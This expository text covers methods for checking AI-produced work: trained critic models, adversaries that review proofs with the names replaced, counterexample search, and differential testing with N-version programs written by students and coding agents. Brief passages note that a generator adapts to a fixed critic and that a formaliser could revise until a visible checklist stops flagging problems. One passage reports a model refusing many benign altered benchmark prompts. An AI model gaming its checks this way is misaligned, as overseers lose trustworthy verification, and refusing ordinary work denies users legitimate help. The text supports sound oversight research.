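CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, is an early example of a model trained for free-form review. It reads a question and the code written to answer it, quotes suspicious passages and comments on each one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how it was trained. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They tried to make bugs that an existing critic would miss in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

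The planted bugs seem to have been important, since critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters disagreed more about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to.

CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model both caught many more planted bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. Both models invented problems more often than people did, but CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT.

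Longer critiques caught more bugs and contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues used this to make the trade-off adjustable. They generated many candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

score = predicted human rating + *k* × number of quoted passages.

A larger *k* favours longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more invented ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted or edited them caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with this help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

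McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person checked the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two percentages are not quite comparable, since the first seems to cover only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

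McAleese and colleagues had people judge whether a reported bug was real. *Cross-Context Review* instead counted every report outside the planted errors as false, which can badly understate precision. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers planted false claims for models to repeat in their answers, then had other models judge those answers. When the researchers reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by hand, 22 pointed to other real errors, two came from labeling mistakes, and one was unclear.

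### A critic that looks for one likely failure

A critic with a fixed checklist checks every output for the same things. *RLAC* (2025) instead trains a critic to predict where a particular output will fail. For a program, the critic might propose an input that it expects the program to handle wrongly. An external validator then runs the test. The critic earns a reward if the program fails, and the generator earns one if the program passes, so the critic gains nothing by inventing a bug.

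The reasoning starts from the fact that one failure makes an output wrong. Let *R*(*a*, *c*) be 1 if output *a* meets requirement *c*, and 0 if it does not. The output is correct only if

min over all *c* of *R*(*a*, *c*) = 1.

Checking every requirement takes a lot of work, and for most programs it is impossible because there are too many possible inputs. The critic's job is to find an unmet requirement (one with the value 0) without checking them all.

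In a test on eight-sentence biographies, the validator checked facts against Wikipedia. RLAC used 76,800 checks during training, compared with 438,949 for a method that checked every fact. Its final biographies were also slightly more accurate, with 88.9% of facts correct against 86.7%. The method depended on the validator's verdicts. When the researchers replaced them with random ones in a test on a smaller model, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 60.7% during training.

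A critic that did not learn became less useful as the generator adapted to it. Over three rounds of training on code, the share of its proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. The difference in the final programs was small, with 93.3% against 92.1% of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark solved, a difference of two problems.

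A fixed checklist could fail in a similar way if the formaliser has access to the items and revises its work until the critic reports no more problems. The effect should be weaker when nobody is training the formaliser, but it is still a reason to change some items between rounds.

Lean can be the validator for some objections to a formalised claim, such as an objection that the strict inequality fails at *p* = 1, but it can't judge objections about what the claim's author meant.

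### Finding a fault and repairing it

A critic may notice that a sentence is wrong but misidentify the error, then propose a repair that makes things worse. In *MAMM-REFINE*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore test these steps separately on summaries of interviews and meetings. To test detection, they had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decide whether the source supported each sentence. Each model was right about 72% of the time on one dataset and 77% on the other, with supported and unsupported sentences weighted equally. After the two models discussed their answers, the figures rose to 74.3% and 80.2%.

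To evaluate explanations, Wan and colleagues checked whether the model described the same error a person had described, because a model can correctly answer "no" for the wrong reason. Using several models gave consistent gains when they chose between finished explanations or repairs, but not when each model rewrote its own after reading the others'.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained critics according to the repairs that followed. For each critique, the model that had written the original answer produced five revisions, and a judging model compared each with the original. The critique's *utility* is the average result:

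utility = (revisions preferred + ½ × ties) / number of revisions.

If the judge prefers three revisions, calls one a tie and rejects one, the utility is 0.7. A value of 0.5 means that the critique brought no net improvement. For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained other critics to write critiques that the judge preferred when it read the critiques themselves. GPT-4 then judged the revisions in the final test:

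| Critic | Before training | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained on better repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |

Training on preferred critiques hardly helped the first critic and made the second less useful, so a critique can look better to a judge without leading to a better repair. The two methods also used different training formulas, which may explain part of the gap. The original model scored 72.6% when it revised its answer without a separate critic, slightly better than with the untrained LLaMA-2 critic. These models are small and old, and stronger critics may do better without special training.

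Reward models, which are trained to predict which response people will prefer, are also better at judging responses than at guiding training. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, the reward model Skywork picked the better of two responses in 98.1% of reasoning problems, compared with 88.5% for checklist scores. But training the smaller model with Skywork lowered its FollowBench result from 71.4% to 69.5%, while training it with checklists raised the result to 75.3%.

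## The adversary: attacking the claim with its symbols removed

The critic usually reads the artefact in its original notation, where a well-chosen name can make a weak step look sound. The adversary works without that notation. Either the names are replaced with meaningless ones or the content is retold in plain words, and the two methods expose different faults.

### Meaningless names

The idea of testing a system by renaming its parts predates language models. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI programs that seemed to understand things only because their programmers had used English labels. Such a program might store the idea that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two empty tokens, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott advised the programmer to put arbitrary tokens in key places and "see if he still admires his system", a passage that Eliezer Yudkowsky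 quotes in *Truly Part of You*. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 leaves only IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which is much less impressive. In a similar passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott advises a researcher whose program has a main loop called UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something.

Yudkowsky goes further and replaces all three names, which gives G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could tell from this whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers. Deleted names "don't grow back" because nothing else in the program determines what they were.

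The validity of a formal proof depends on its definitions and steps, not on what its names suggest to a reader. Renaming the symbols consistently, without giving two things the same name, therefore leaves a valid proof valid and an invalid one invalid. A reviewer who accepts one version and rejects the other has made at least one mistake. A single difference is weak evidence that the names caused it, since a model can also give two verdicts on identical text. If the two versions keep getting different verdicts over several reviews of each, the reviewer was relying on the names.

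The renamed copy should leave out comments and titles, which often repeat the original names. Names from the proof assistant's library should stay, because their definitions are outside the file and the adversary may be unable to look them up.

### Plain words

Retelling the claim without formulas allows a different test, of whether the claim is true of the thing it describes. A made-up example shows how the two tests differ.

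A railway claims that passengers never save money by splitting a journey into two tickets. The formaliser treats stations as points on a line, makes the fare proportional to distance, and writes:

distance(*x*, *y*) = (*x* − *y*)²

The proof then assumes that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third. This step looks correct when the function is called `distance`, because it is true of ordinary distances. If the function is called `g17` instead, the adversary has only the formula to judge the step by. For stations at 0, 1 and 2, the formula gives 4 for the direct journey from 0 to 2 and 1 + 1 = 2 for the journey through 1, so the step is false.

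The plain version could easily fail to reveal this. "The direct route is never longer than a route through another station" is true of a straight railway line, so the adversary has no reason to object.

The formaliser now replaces the square with |*x* − *y*|. The proof is correct, and renaming can reveal nothing more. In the retelling, passengers pay by distance, so nobody saves money by buying two tickets. An adversary that knows about railways can question whether fares depend only on distance. Suppose the fare is 30 cents per kilometre at peak times and 20 cents afterwards, and a ticket is charged at the peak rate throughout if the journey starts at a peak time. A single ticket for a 20-kilometre journey starting at a peak time costs €6. Two 10-kilometre tickets, the second starting after the peak, cost €3 + €2 = €5. The railway's claim is therefore false even though the theorem is true.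 Renaming could not have shown this, because the formal version does not include the time of day.

A reteller that worked from the formula might have described a fare that grows with the square of the distance, which would have exposed the first fault too. But models often copy a suggestive name rather than work from the formula, as Amrollahi and colleagues noticed in their back-translations, so it makes sense to replace the names before asking for the retelling. The retelling can also lose a condition of the original claim, and someone should therefore compare any objection with the original before changing the proof.

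### Asking for a counterexample

The adversary's instructions also differ from a reviewer's. It has to find a case in which every hypothesis holds but the conclusion fails, rather than judge whether a proof is correct.

Many theorems have the form "for every *x*, if *H*(*x*) then *C*(*x*)", where *H* is the hypotheses and *C* is the conclusion. A *counterexample* is a value *a* for which *H*(*a*) is true and *C*(*a*) is false. It may be hard to find, but checking it often takes only a short calculation, so nobody has to trust the model that proposed it. Suppose the adversary offers *p* = 0.3 as a counterexample to the theorem `vote`. The conclusion fails there, since 3*p*² − 2*p*³ is 0.216. But the first hypothesis requires *p* to be greater than 1/2, so a program can reject this attempt immediately.

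An objection such as "the argument may not handle dependence properly" is harder to check than a counterexample. Someone who knows the subject has to decide what the objection means, whether it is true and whether it matters. A counterexample makes the objection specific, shows that it is true and often shows what to repair. In the railway example, the claim needs the extra condition that the rate per kilometre does not depend on the time of travel.

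The adversary should attack the steps of a proof as well as its conclusion. For example, someone might try to prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n* by saying that *n*² and *n* are both even. The conclusion is true, so it has no counterexample, but the reason is false when *n* = 3. Claims that something exists need a different approach, because no single case can refute them.

If the adversary finds nothing, the claim may still be false. The result is more informative if the adversary lists the cases it tried. These should include the smallest cases, the endpoints of each range, ties, and cases that drop one hypothesis at a time.

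A model told to refute a claim may also invent a fault, so a hostile audit of a proof, like those in Weinhold's project, could do the kind of damage that Zhou and colleagues saw in technical documents. The instructions should allow "no counterexample found" as an answer, and where possible a program should test each proposed case, as in *RLAC*.

### Experiments with changed names

Most experiments on renaming ask models to solve problems or interpret code, so they provide only indirect evidence of how much a reviewer might depend on names.

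In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) made four versions of each of 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, by renaming the variables. In a problem about the volume of a buoy, *V* became `volume`, the unrelated word `calendar`, the misleading name `surfacearea`, or the string `mnbvcxza`. They tested 18 models, and the table gives the percentage of problems that each of four of them solved.

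| Model | Original | Descriptive names | Unrelated words | Misleading names | Garbled strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 |

Garbled strings lowered the scores of all 18 models, by at most 5.4 percentage points. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell from 58.8% to 47.1% on a sample of 85 problems. That drop was statistically significant, but its smaller drops for the other three kinds of name were not.

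Small changes in the total can hide many changes on individual problems. With descriptive names alone, the 18 models failed 30.0% of the problems they had each solved in the original version. The total hardly moved, because models also solved problems that they had failed before. Each model answered each version only once, so much of the 30.0% is probably chance variation. Garbled strings raised the figure to 35.7%, so losing all meaning added about six points. If an adversary's verdict changes after a single renaming, the change may therefore reflect only its usual inconsistency.

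Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 63.5% when Hao and colleagues changed the mathematical setting of each problem but kept the plan of the proof, so names were not the main weakness in this experiment. However, some of the rewritten problems were probably harder.

Some newer models seem to cope well with strange notation if they know the rule behind it. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways and told the models how to reverse each change. One change gave words the opposite of their usual meaning, and another wrapped terms in functions that did nothing, so that *p* became 3(*p*). Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts, and some open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. These results also cover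 text written backwards or in a grid, so they do not isolate the effect of names. The refusals matter in practice because an adversary that refuses to read the renamed claim cannot test it.

Older experiments reported larger or more general effects, but at least one of those results now looks weaker. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark made from 100 school arithmetic problems, each rewritten 50 times with different names and numbers. All 25 models in the original study seemed to do worse on the rewritten problems. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The larger numbers in the rewritten problems accounted for four of those eight changes.

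In *MMLU-SR*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) replaced key terms in multiple-choice questions with dummy words and supplied a definition of each. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 79.2% when they replaced terms in the question only, to 75.7% in the answers only, and to 69.5% in both.

For programs, the effect depends on the task. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, had models summarise code before and after renaming. GPT-4o recognised one program as Minesweeper from its original names, but without them it only gave a line-by-line description of how the code updated a grid. Its average score for summaries of whole classes, which are larger units of code, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On solutions to programming contests, where names are already short and uninformative, it fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. GPT-4o also scored the summaries.

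Renaming also often made it harder for models to predict a program's output, even though this task should not require meaningful names. In a set of 37 complex programs, DeepSeek V3 was right 90.0% of the time with the original names, 85.5% with placeholders such as `var1`, and 69.3% with strings that were hard to tell apart. Misleading names had almost no effect, at 88.8%. Llama 4 Maverick improved slightly with placeholders, from 81.1% to 83.4%. An adversary should therefore receive meaningless names that are easy to tell apart, because it may mix up similar ones.

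Familiar names can also prompt a model to recall an answer instead of working it out. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input. On the contest programs, Llama 4 Maverick did this nine times with the original names and three times with misleading ones. Similarly, a reviewing model that recognises a famous theorem may accept a faulty proof of it because it recalls that the theorem is true.

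Misleading names can cause a model to misread what a program does. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in programs with names from unrelated programs, and the models' answers often matched the unrelated program's purpose. The effect was smaller when nearby code made the answer clear. Neither special prompts nor extra training removed it, which is a reason to delete misleading names instead of telling the adversary to ignore them. The models tested were mostly older ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, but *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found a related problem in Claude Opus 4.6, which kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed disguised code.

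Some of the largest figures combine renaming with other changes. *Names Don't Matter* (2026), which proposes a model design unaffected by renaming, cites drops of up to 70% on coding tasks from a set of changes that included renaming.

### When a name carries information

A model that does worse without names may have lost information it needed. One *MMLU-SR* question asks which disease's carriers can be identified by testing enzyme activity. The answer is Tay-Sachs disease, which involves a missing enzyme. Wang and colleagues replaced its name with a dummy word, defined as a rare genetic disorder that destroys nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord. ChatGPT-4 took this for Huntington's disease and chose the wrong answer. The definition leaves out the missing enzyme, so the mistake is weak evidence that the model cannot reason about the disease.

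The result was more extreme on the benchmark's questions about moral scenarios, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 14.3% when only the answers changed. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so the new wording probably caused some systematic confusion.

In a review, the name may be the evidence of the fault. If a function called `compute_max` adds up its inputs, anyone who reads the name and the code can see that something is wrong. After it is renamed `f12`, it looks like a correct function for adding numbers. The critic should therefore compare names with definitions before the adversary sees the renamed copy, or the adversary should receive a separate description of what each part is for.

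Removing names could also cause false alarms, if the adversary objects to something that a name would have explained. But precision rose in the one direct measurement here, which was for a different task. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), models identified the algorithms in programs. Random names raised their precision but lowered recall by 4 to 5 percentage points. Precision may have risen partly because a method called "sort" could no longer lead the model to report a sorting algorithm that was not there.

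Models can sometimes recover names deleted from code, because the structure offers clues to what they were. In *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), a study of 175,864 methods from disguised programs, models recovered suitable names best when they saw the surrounding class and the code linked to the method by direct calls. An adversary with that context loses less information, but it may also guess a misleading name that had been removed.

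An experiment could give one reviewer several versions of the same proofs, half of them sound and half with a planted error, to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of removing a misleading suggestion.

| Version of the proof | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The original text, reviewed again | Chance variation between reviews |
| Different but equally descriptive names | The effect of unfamiliar wording |
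| Meaningless names | The combined effect of losing information and suggestion |
| Meaningless names with full definitions | The effect of losing the suggestion alone |
| Misleading names | Whether verdicts follow the names |

If the reviewer does worse with meaningless names but recovers when given the definitions, the names were supplying useful information. Someone has to check that each definition contains everything the proof needs, or the experiment will repeat the problem with Tay-Sachs disease.

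The sound proofs are necessary because a reviewer can find more errors by rejecting more proofs. Suppose it rejects 60 of 100 faulty proofs and 10 of 100 sound ones with the original names. If renaming changes these numbers to 75 and 10, the original names probably made errors harder to notice. If it changes them to 75 and 25, the reviewer has found 15 more errors but also raised 15 more false alarms, and may only have become more likely to reject any proof.

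## The translator: rebuilding the work in a second language

The critic and the adversary report problems in the existing artefact, while the translator rebuilds it in a second language. If the artefact is a program, both versions run on the same inputs and someone investigates every difference in their outputs. This is called *differential testing*, and it is useful when nobody knows the right answers in advance, because it only requires comparing the two outputs.

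The translator usually starts from the written specification in a fresh session, so that it can't see the first program. Someone generates a file of inputs, runs both programs on it, and uses a short script to list the inputs for which the outputs differ. For each one, a person or a model looks for the smallest input that still shows the difference, then prints both programs' intermediate values to find where they first differ. In the voting example, if each script had printed its verdict on all eight combinations of answers as well as the total, the verdicts would have differed on the three combinations with exactly one right answer, which would have pointed to the faulty comparison.

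When the two programs' outputs differ, the cause may be a mistake in either program, an ambiguous sentence in the specification, or rounding. If the translator just edits its program until the outputs match, no one learns which version was wrong. After a repair, both programs should run on all the inputs again, since one fault can hide another.

### Starting from the specification or from the program

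It is often easier to give the translator the existing program, but then it tends to copy the program's mistakes. *Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) describes a system that translates faulty programs into languages in which the model is better at repairing them. Of 4,318 programs that gave wrong answers, 3,881 still gave wrong answers after translation, which is about 90%. (Some of the 3,881 may have gone wrong in a new way, since the count only records that the answer was still wrong.)

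Translation removed some faults specific to the original language. A missing semicolon in a C program no longer mattered when the model rewrote the program in Python, and a C program that had used too much memory passed its tests after being rewritten in Rust.

Translating the program is a good test when the suspected fault is in a compiler, a package or the language itself, because the logic should stay the same. To find logical mistakes, the translator needs the specification instead of the code. It also should not receive expected outputs from the first program, because it may adjust its own work to reproduce them.

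A program rebuilt from the specification repeats the specification's errors, such as a wrong definition of a majority. Two programs can contain the same mistake even when the specification is clear, and researchers have been measuring how often this happens since the 1980s.

### N-version programming and the 1986 experiment

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978, by analogy with hardware that has duplicate components. It was soon used in safety-critical systems, usually with two versions. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs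 disagreed.

The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail on only about three inputs in a million. Some supporters concluded that the versions did not need to be very reliable, and one suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, evaluates 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter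 out the same mistakes from every program.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. For each input, they compared 241 results from each program with those of a reference program and counted any difference as a failure. Most of the 241 were intermediate results, so the comparison could reveal a wrong condition even when the final launch decision was right.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

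To see how many coincidences independence would produce, let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be the programs' failure rates. For a single input:

P(no failures) = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

P(exactly one) = P(no failures) × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)]

P(two or more) = 1 − P(no failures) − P(exactly one)

Multiplying the last probability by a million gives the expected number of coincidences, μ. According to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, it is 127. The test statistic measures how far the observed number *K* lies above μ, in standard deviations:

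*z* = (*K* − μ) / √(μ × (1 − P(two or more)))

Knight and Leveson needed a value above 2.33 to reject independence with 99% confidence, and got 100.51.

About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs. One condition asks whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot the second case. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed on every input that defeated the second. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been corrected after an earlier experiment. They blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. (Eckhardt and Lee had shown in theory in 1985 why failures coincide when some inputs are harder than others.)

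The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised it. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The two had originally concluded, fairly cautiously, that N-version programming might still help but could be less reliable than the theory predicted.

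The result also undermines the common testing shortcut of treating an output as correct because two programs agree on it. Two earlier experiments had done this, so they could easily have missed an error that both programs shared.

### Inputs, seeds and tolerances

A fault that affects few inputs takes many tests to find. If it affects a share *f* of the inputs, *n* random tests will find it with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. In one of the 1986 programs, the student typed `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, which caused 1,297 failures in a million tests. Two hundred random tests would miss this fault about 77% of the time, but 5,000 would almost certainly catch it.

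Random inputs rarely land exactly on a boundary, so someone has to add boundary cases on purpose. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had one agent write scripts that generated random, extreme and adversarial inputs, while another checked that the inputs obeyed the problem's rules. This produced ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases for each of 224 programming problems. To check the tests, the researchers made small changes to correct programs, and the tests detected 86.1% of the changes. Some of the undetected changes did not affect what the program did.

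A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed usually gives different numbers in Python and R. Setting the seed to 42 in both therefore does not make two simulations comparable. A better approach is to save one list of random numbers and have both programs read it.

If that isn't possible, the comparison has to allow for chance. Suppose two correct simulations each use 10,000 runs to estimate the voting panel's accuracy, which is 0.896. Each estimate has a standard error of √(0.896 × 0.104 / 10,000), or about 0.003, and their difference has a standard error of about 0.0043. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.005, but a gap of 0.02 needs an explanation.

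Correct programs can also give different results because of rounding. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The comparison needs a *tolerance*, the largest difference to ignore, and it is best to set it before anyone sees the results. The tolerance needs to be loose enough to avoid false alarms but tight enough to catch real errors.

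Knight and Leveson gave all the students the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision. Four of the programs still went wrong, because they compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The cosines of 0 and 0.001 radians differ by only 0.0000005. With a tolerance of 0.000001, the cosines count as equal, although the angles differ by a thousand times that.

A tolerance on the final output doesn't help if the output is "yes" or "no", since a tiny rounding difference near a threshold can flip the answer. Both programs should therefore also report the number they compared with the threshold.

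### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. They used five agent systems with 23 models in total, and asked each model for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. The agents received the original specification, 15 examples and the comparison function.

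Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the others did not produce the required file, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. The 48 accepted programs then ran on the same one million random inputs.

Twenty-seven programs never failed. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. That ratio is down from about ten in 1986, but still far too high to be chance (*z* = 29.20).

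Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake in two related conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), the circle through all three has radius 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 around the origin also contains them. A faulty program will therefore wrongly reject a radius of 2.2.

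Ron and colleagues say that weaknesses in the specification explain most of the errors. That seems to overstate the specification's role, because the circle condition is difficult but not ambiguous. They did find a real ambiguity in two conditions about angles. A program can check whether an angle is less than π − ε, or whether the angle on the other side is greater than π + ε. These checks are equivalent in exact arithmetic. But the comparison function's tolerance grows with the numbers compared, so it is larger around π + ε, and the two checks can disagree in very close cases.

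The researchers also simulated majority votes by every possible group of three from the 48 programs, a total of 17,296 groups.

| | Single programs | Majority votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| No observed failure | 27 (56.25%) | 11,844 (68.48%) |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Failures in the worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting helps despite the shared failures because it removes any failure that only one of the three programs has. The worst program produced about 56% of all the failures. Without it, single programs would average about 173 failures, so much of the fall from 387 to 131 comes from outvoting that program.

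Reliable programs also explain most of the 11,844 groups without a failure. In 10,296 of them, at least two of the three programs had never failed, so the vote had to be right whatever the third did. In the other 1,548, two or all three programs had failed, but no two on the same input. Those groups show most clearly that a vote can correct mistakes the programs don't share.

The remaining 5,452 groups failed an average of 416 times each, close to the maximum of 419. The published totals fit a simple explanation, that 18 of the programs fail on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 4,590 groups would contain two of these programs and 816 would contain three, for a total of 5,406, or nearly all the groups that failed.

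This matters for the translator, whose job is to expose faults rather than to vote. In the 4,590 groups, two programs with the fault outvote one without it, but anyone who looks into the disagreement can still find the mistake. The fault causes no disagreement only in the 816 groups where all three programs share it.

If the first of two programs has the fault, 30 of the 47 possible second versions do not fail on the same inputs. A second version chosen at random would therefore expose the fault about 64% of the time, given enough tests. A set of 200 random inputs would include at least one of those 419 inputs about 8% of the time, and a set of 10,000 would include one about 98% of the time.

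Changing the language made little difference. Programs failed together on 419 inputs within each of the three languages, and the Rust programs' only faults were in the two circle conditions. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of different-language pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 63% of same-language pairs. All 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent had no observed failures, so for this problem the choice of agent mattered more than the language.

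The experiment covers a single specification, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. The specification has also been public for decades, so the models' training data may include it or solutions to it.

### Changing the language and changing the model

Nogueira and colleagues covered far more problems and separated the effects of model, language and prompt. They had 12 models write programs for the 224 problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. They used three kinds of prompt, requesting a direct solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of language and prompt.

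The researchers discarded the programs that failed one of three basic tests, about 41% of the total. They then formed random groups from the rest and counted a group as reliable on a problem only if its majority was right on every test. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

To see how much of the possible benefit this was, they calculated

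effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain expected if failures were independent.

A value of 1 would mean that voting achieved the full gain expected if the programs failed independently. The table compares groups whose programs all came from the same model, language or prompt with groups that included at least two models, languages or prompts.

| What varied | Three programs, all the same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, all the same | Five programs, mixed |
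|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

For groups of three, mixing models raised effectiveness by 0.17, mixing languages by 0.07 and mixing prompts by 0.03. These increases cannot be added together, because groups that mixed languages often mixed models too. They are also small in practice. Voting by three programs raised reliability by about two percentage points, which is 43% of the roughly five points expected under full independence. On that rough scale, mixing languages adds about a third of a percentage point and mixing models a little under one.

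The best single model, GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.98, higher than any mixture. The strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Someone with access to a clearly better model may gain more by using it for the first program than by adding a weaker model as translator. But these figures are for voting, and a weaker second program could still expose a fault if someone investigated every disagreement.

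Failures coincided more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs. The researchers also examined roughly 650 faulty programs from 15 problems and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. In one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

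That is encouraging for differential testing, since two programs with the same misconception may still give different outputs that reveal it. But other shared faults produced identical failures. In one problem, many programs used a slow loop where a short formula would do, and they all ran out of time on the same large inputs.

The problems came from programming contests and had precise specifications, so shared failures may be worse when a specification is vague. Most of the models were small or from earlier generations, and the strongest models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Shape of Code argues that mistakes and assumptions tend not to depend on the language, and both experiments broadly support this. A translator that uses a different model from the formaliser is therefore probably a better check on logic than one that only uses a different language.

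### Translating C into Go with a proof of equivalence

Tests compare two programs only on the inputs someone tries. For small functions, a program called an *equivalence checker* can sometimes prove that two versions agree on every input. Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) used one in *Galápagos* to check translations by GPT-4o.

They chose 30 short C functions from six cryptography and multimedia projects. All were *pure*, meaning their output depends only on their inputs and they change nothing else. GPT-4o wrote ten alternatives to each function in C and ten in Go. Each alternative had to compile on its own, compile as part of the original project and pass the project's tests. The checker then compared it with the original in *intermediate code*, a form that both languages pass through before becoming machine code.

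| Stage | C to C | C to Go |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 300 | 300 |
| Compiled alone | 298 | 278 |
| Compiled in the project | 288 | 229 |
| Passed the tests | 248 | 207 |
| Proved equivalent | 97 | 73 |

Only about a third of the Go versions that passed the tests had a proof of equivalence. Some of the others did behave differently from the original. For one C alternative, the checker found two inputs for which the original function returned 13,398,943,041,538 and the new version, which had passed every test, returned 7,235,012,610. But the checker also rejected some versions because it could not process their instructions or ran out of time or memory, so a missing proof does not show that a translation is wrong.

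A proof of equivalence also doesn't show that the original was correct. Galápagos treats the C function as the specification, so a faithful Go version reproduces any logical mistakes in it. Galápagos is meant to protect against *miscompilation*, in which a compiler turns correct source code into wrong machine code. It puts several equivalent versions into one program, which stops if their outputs differ.

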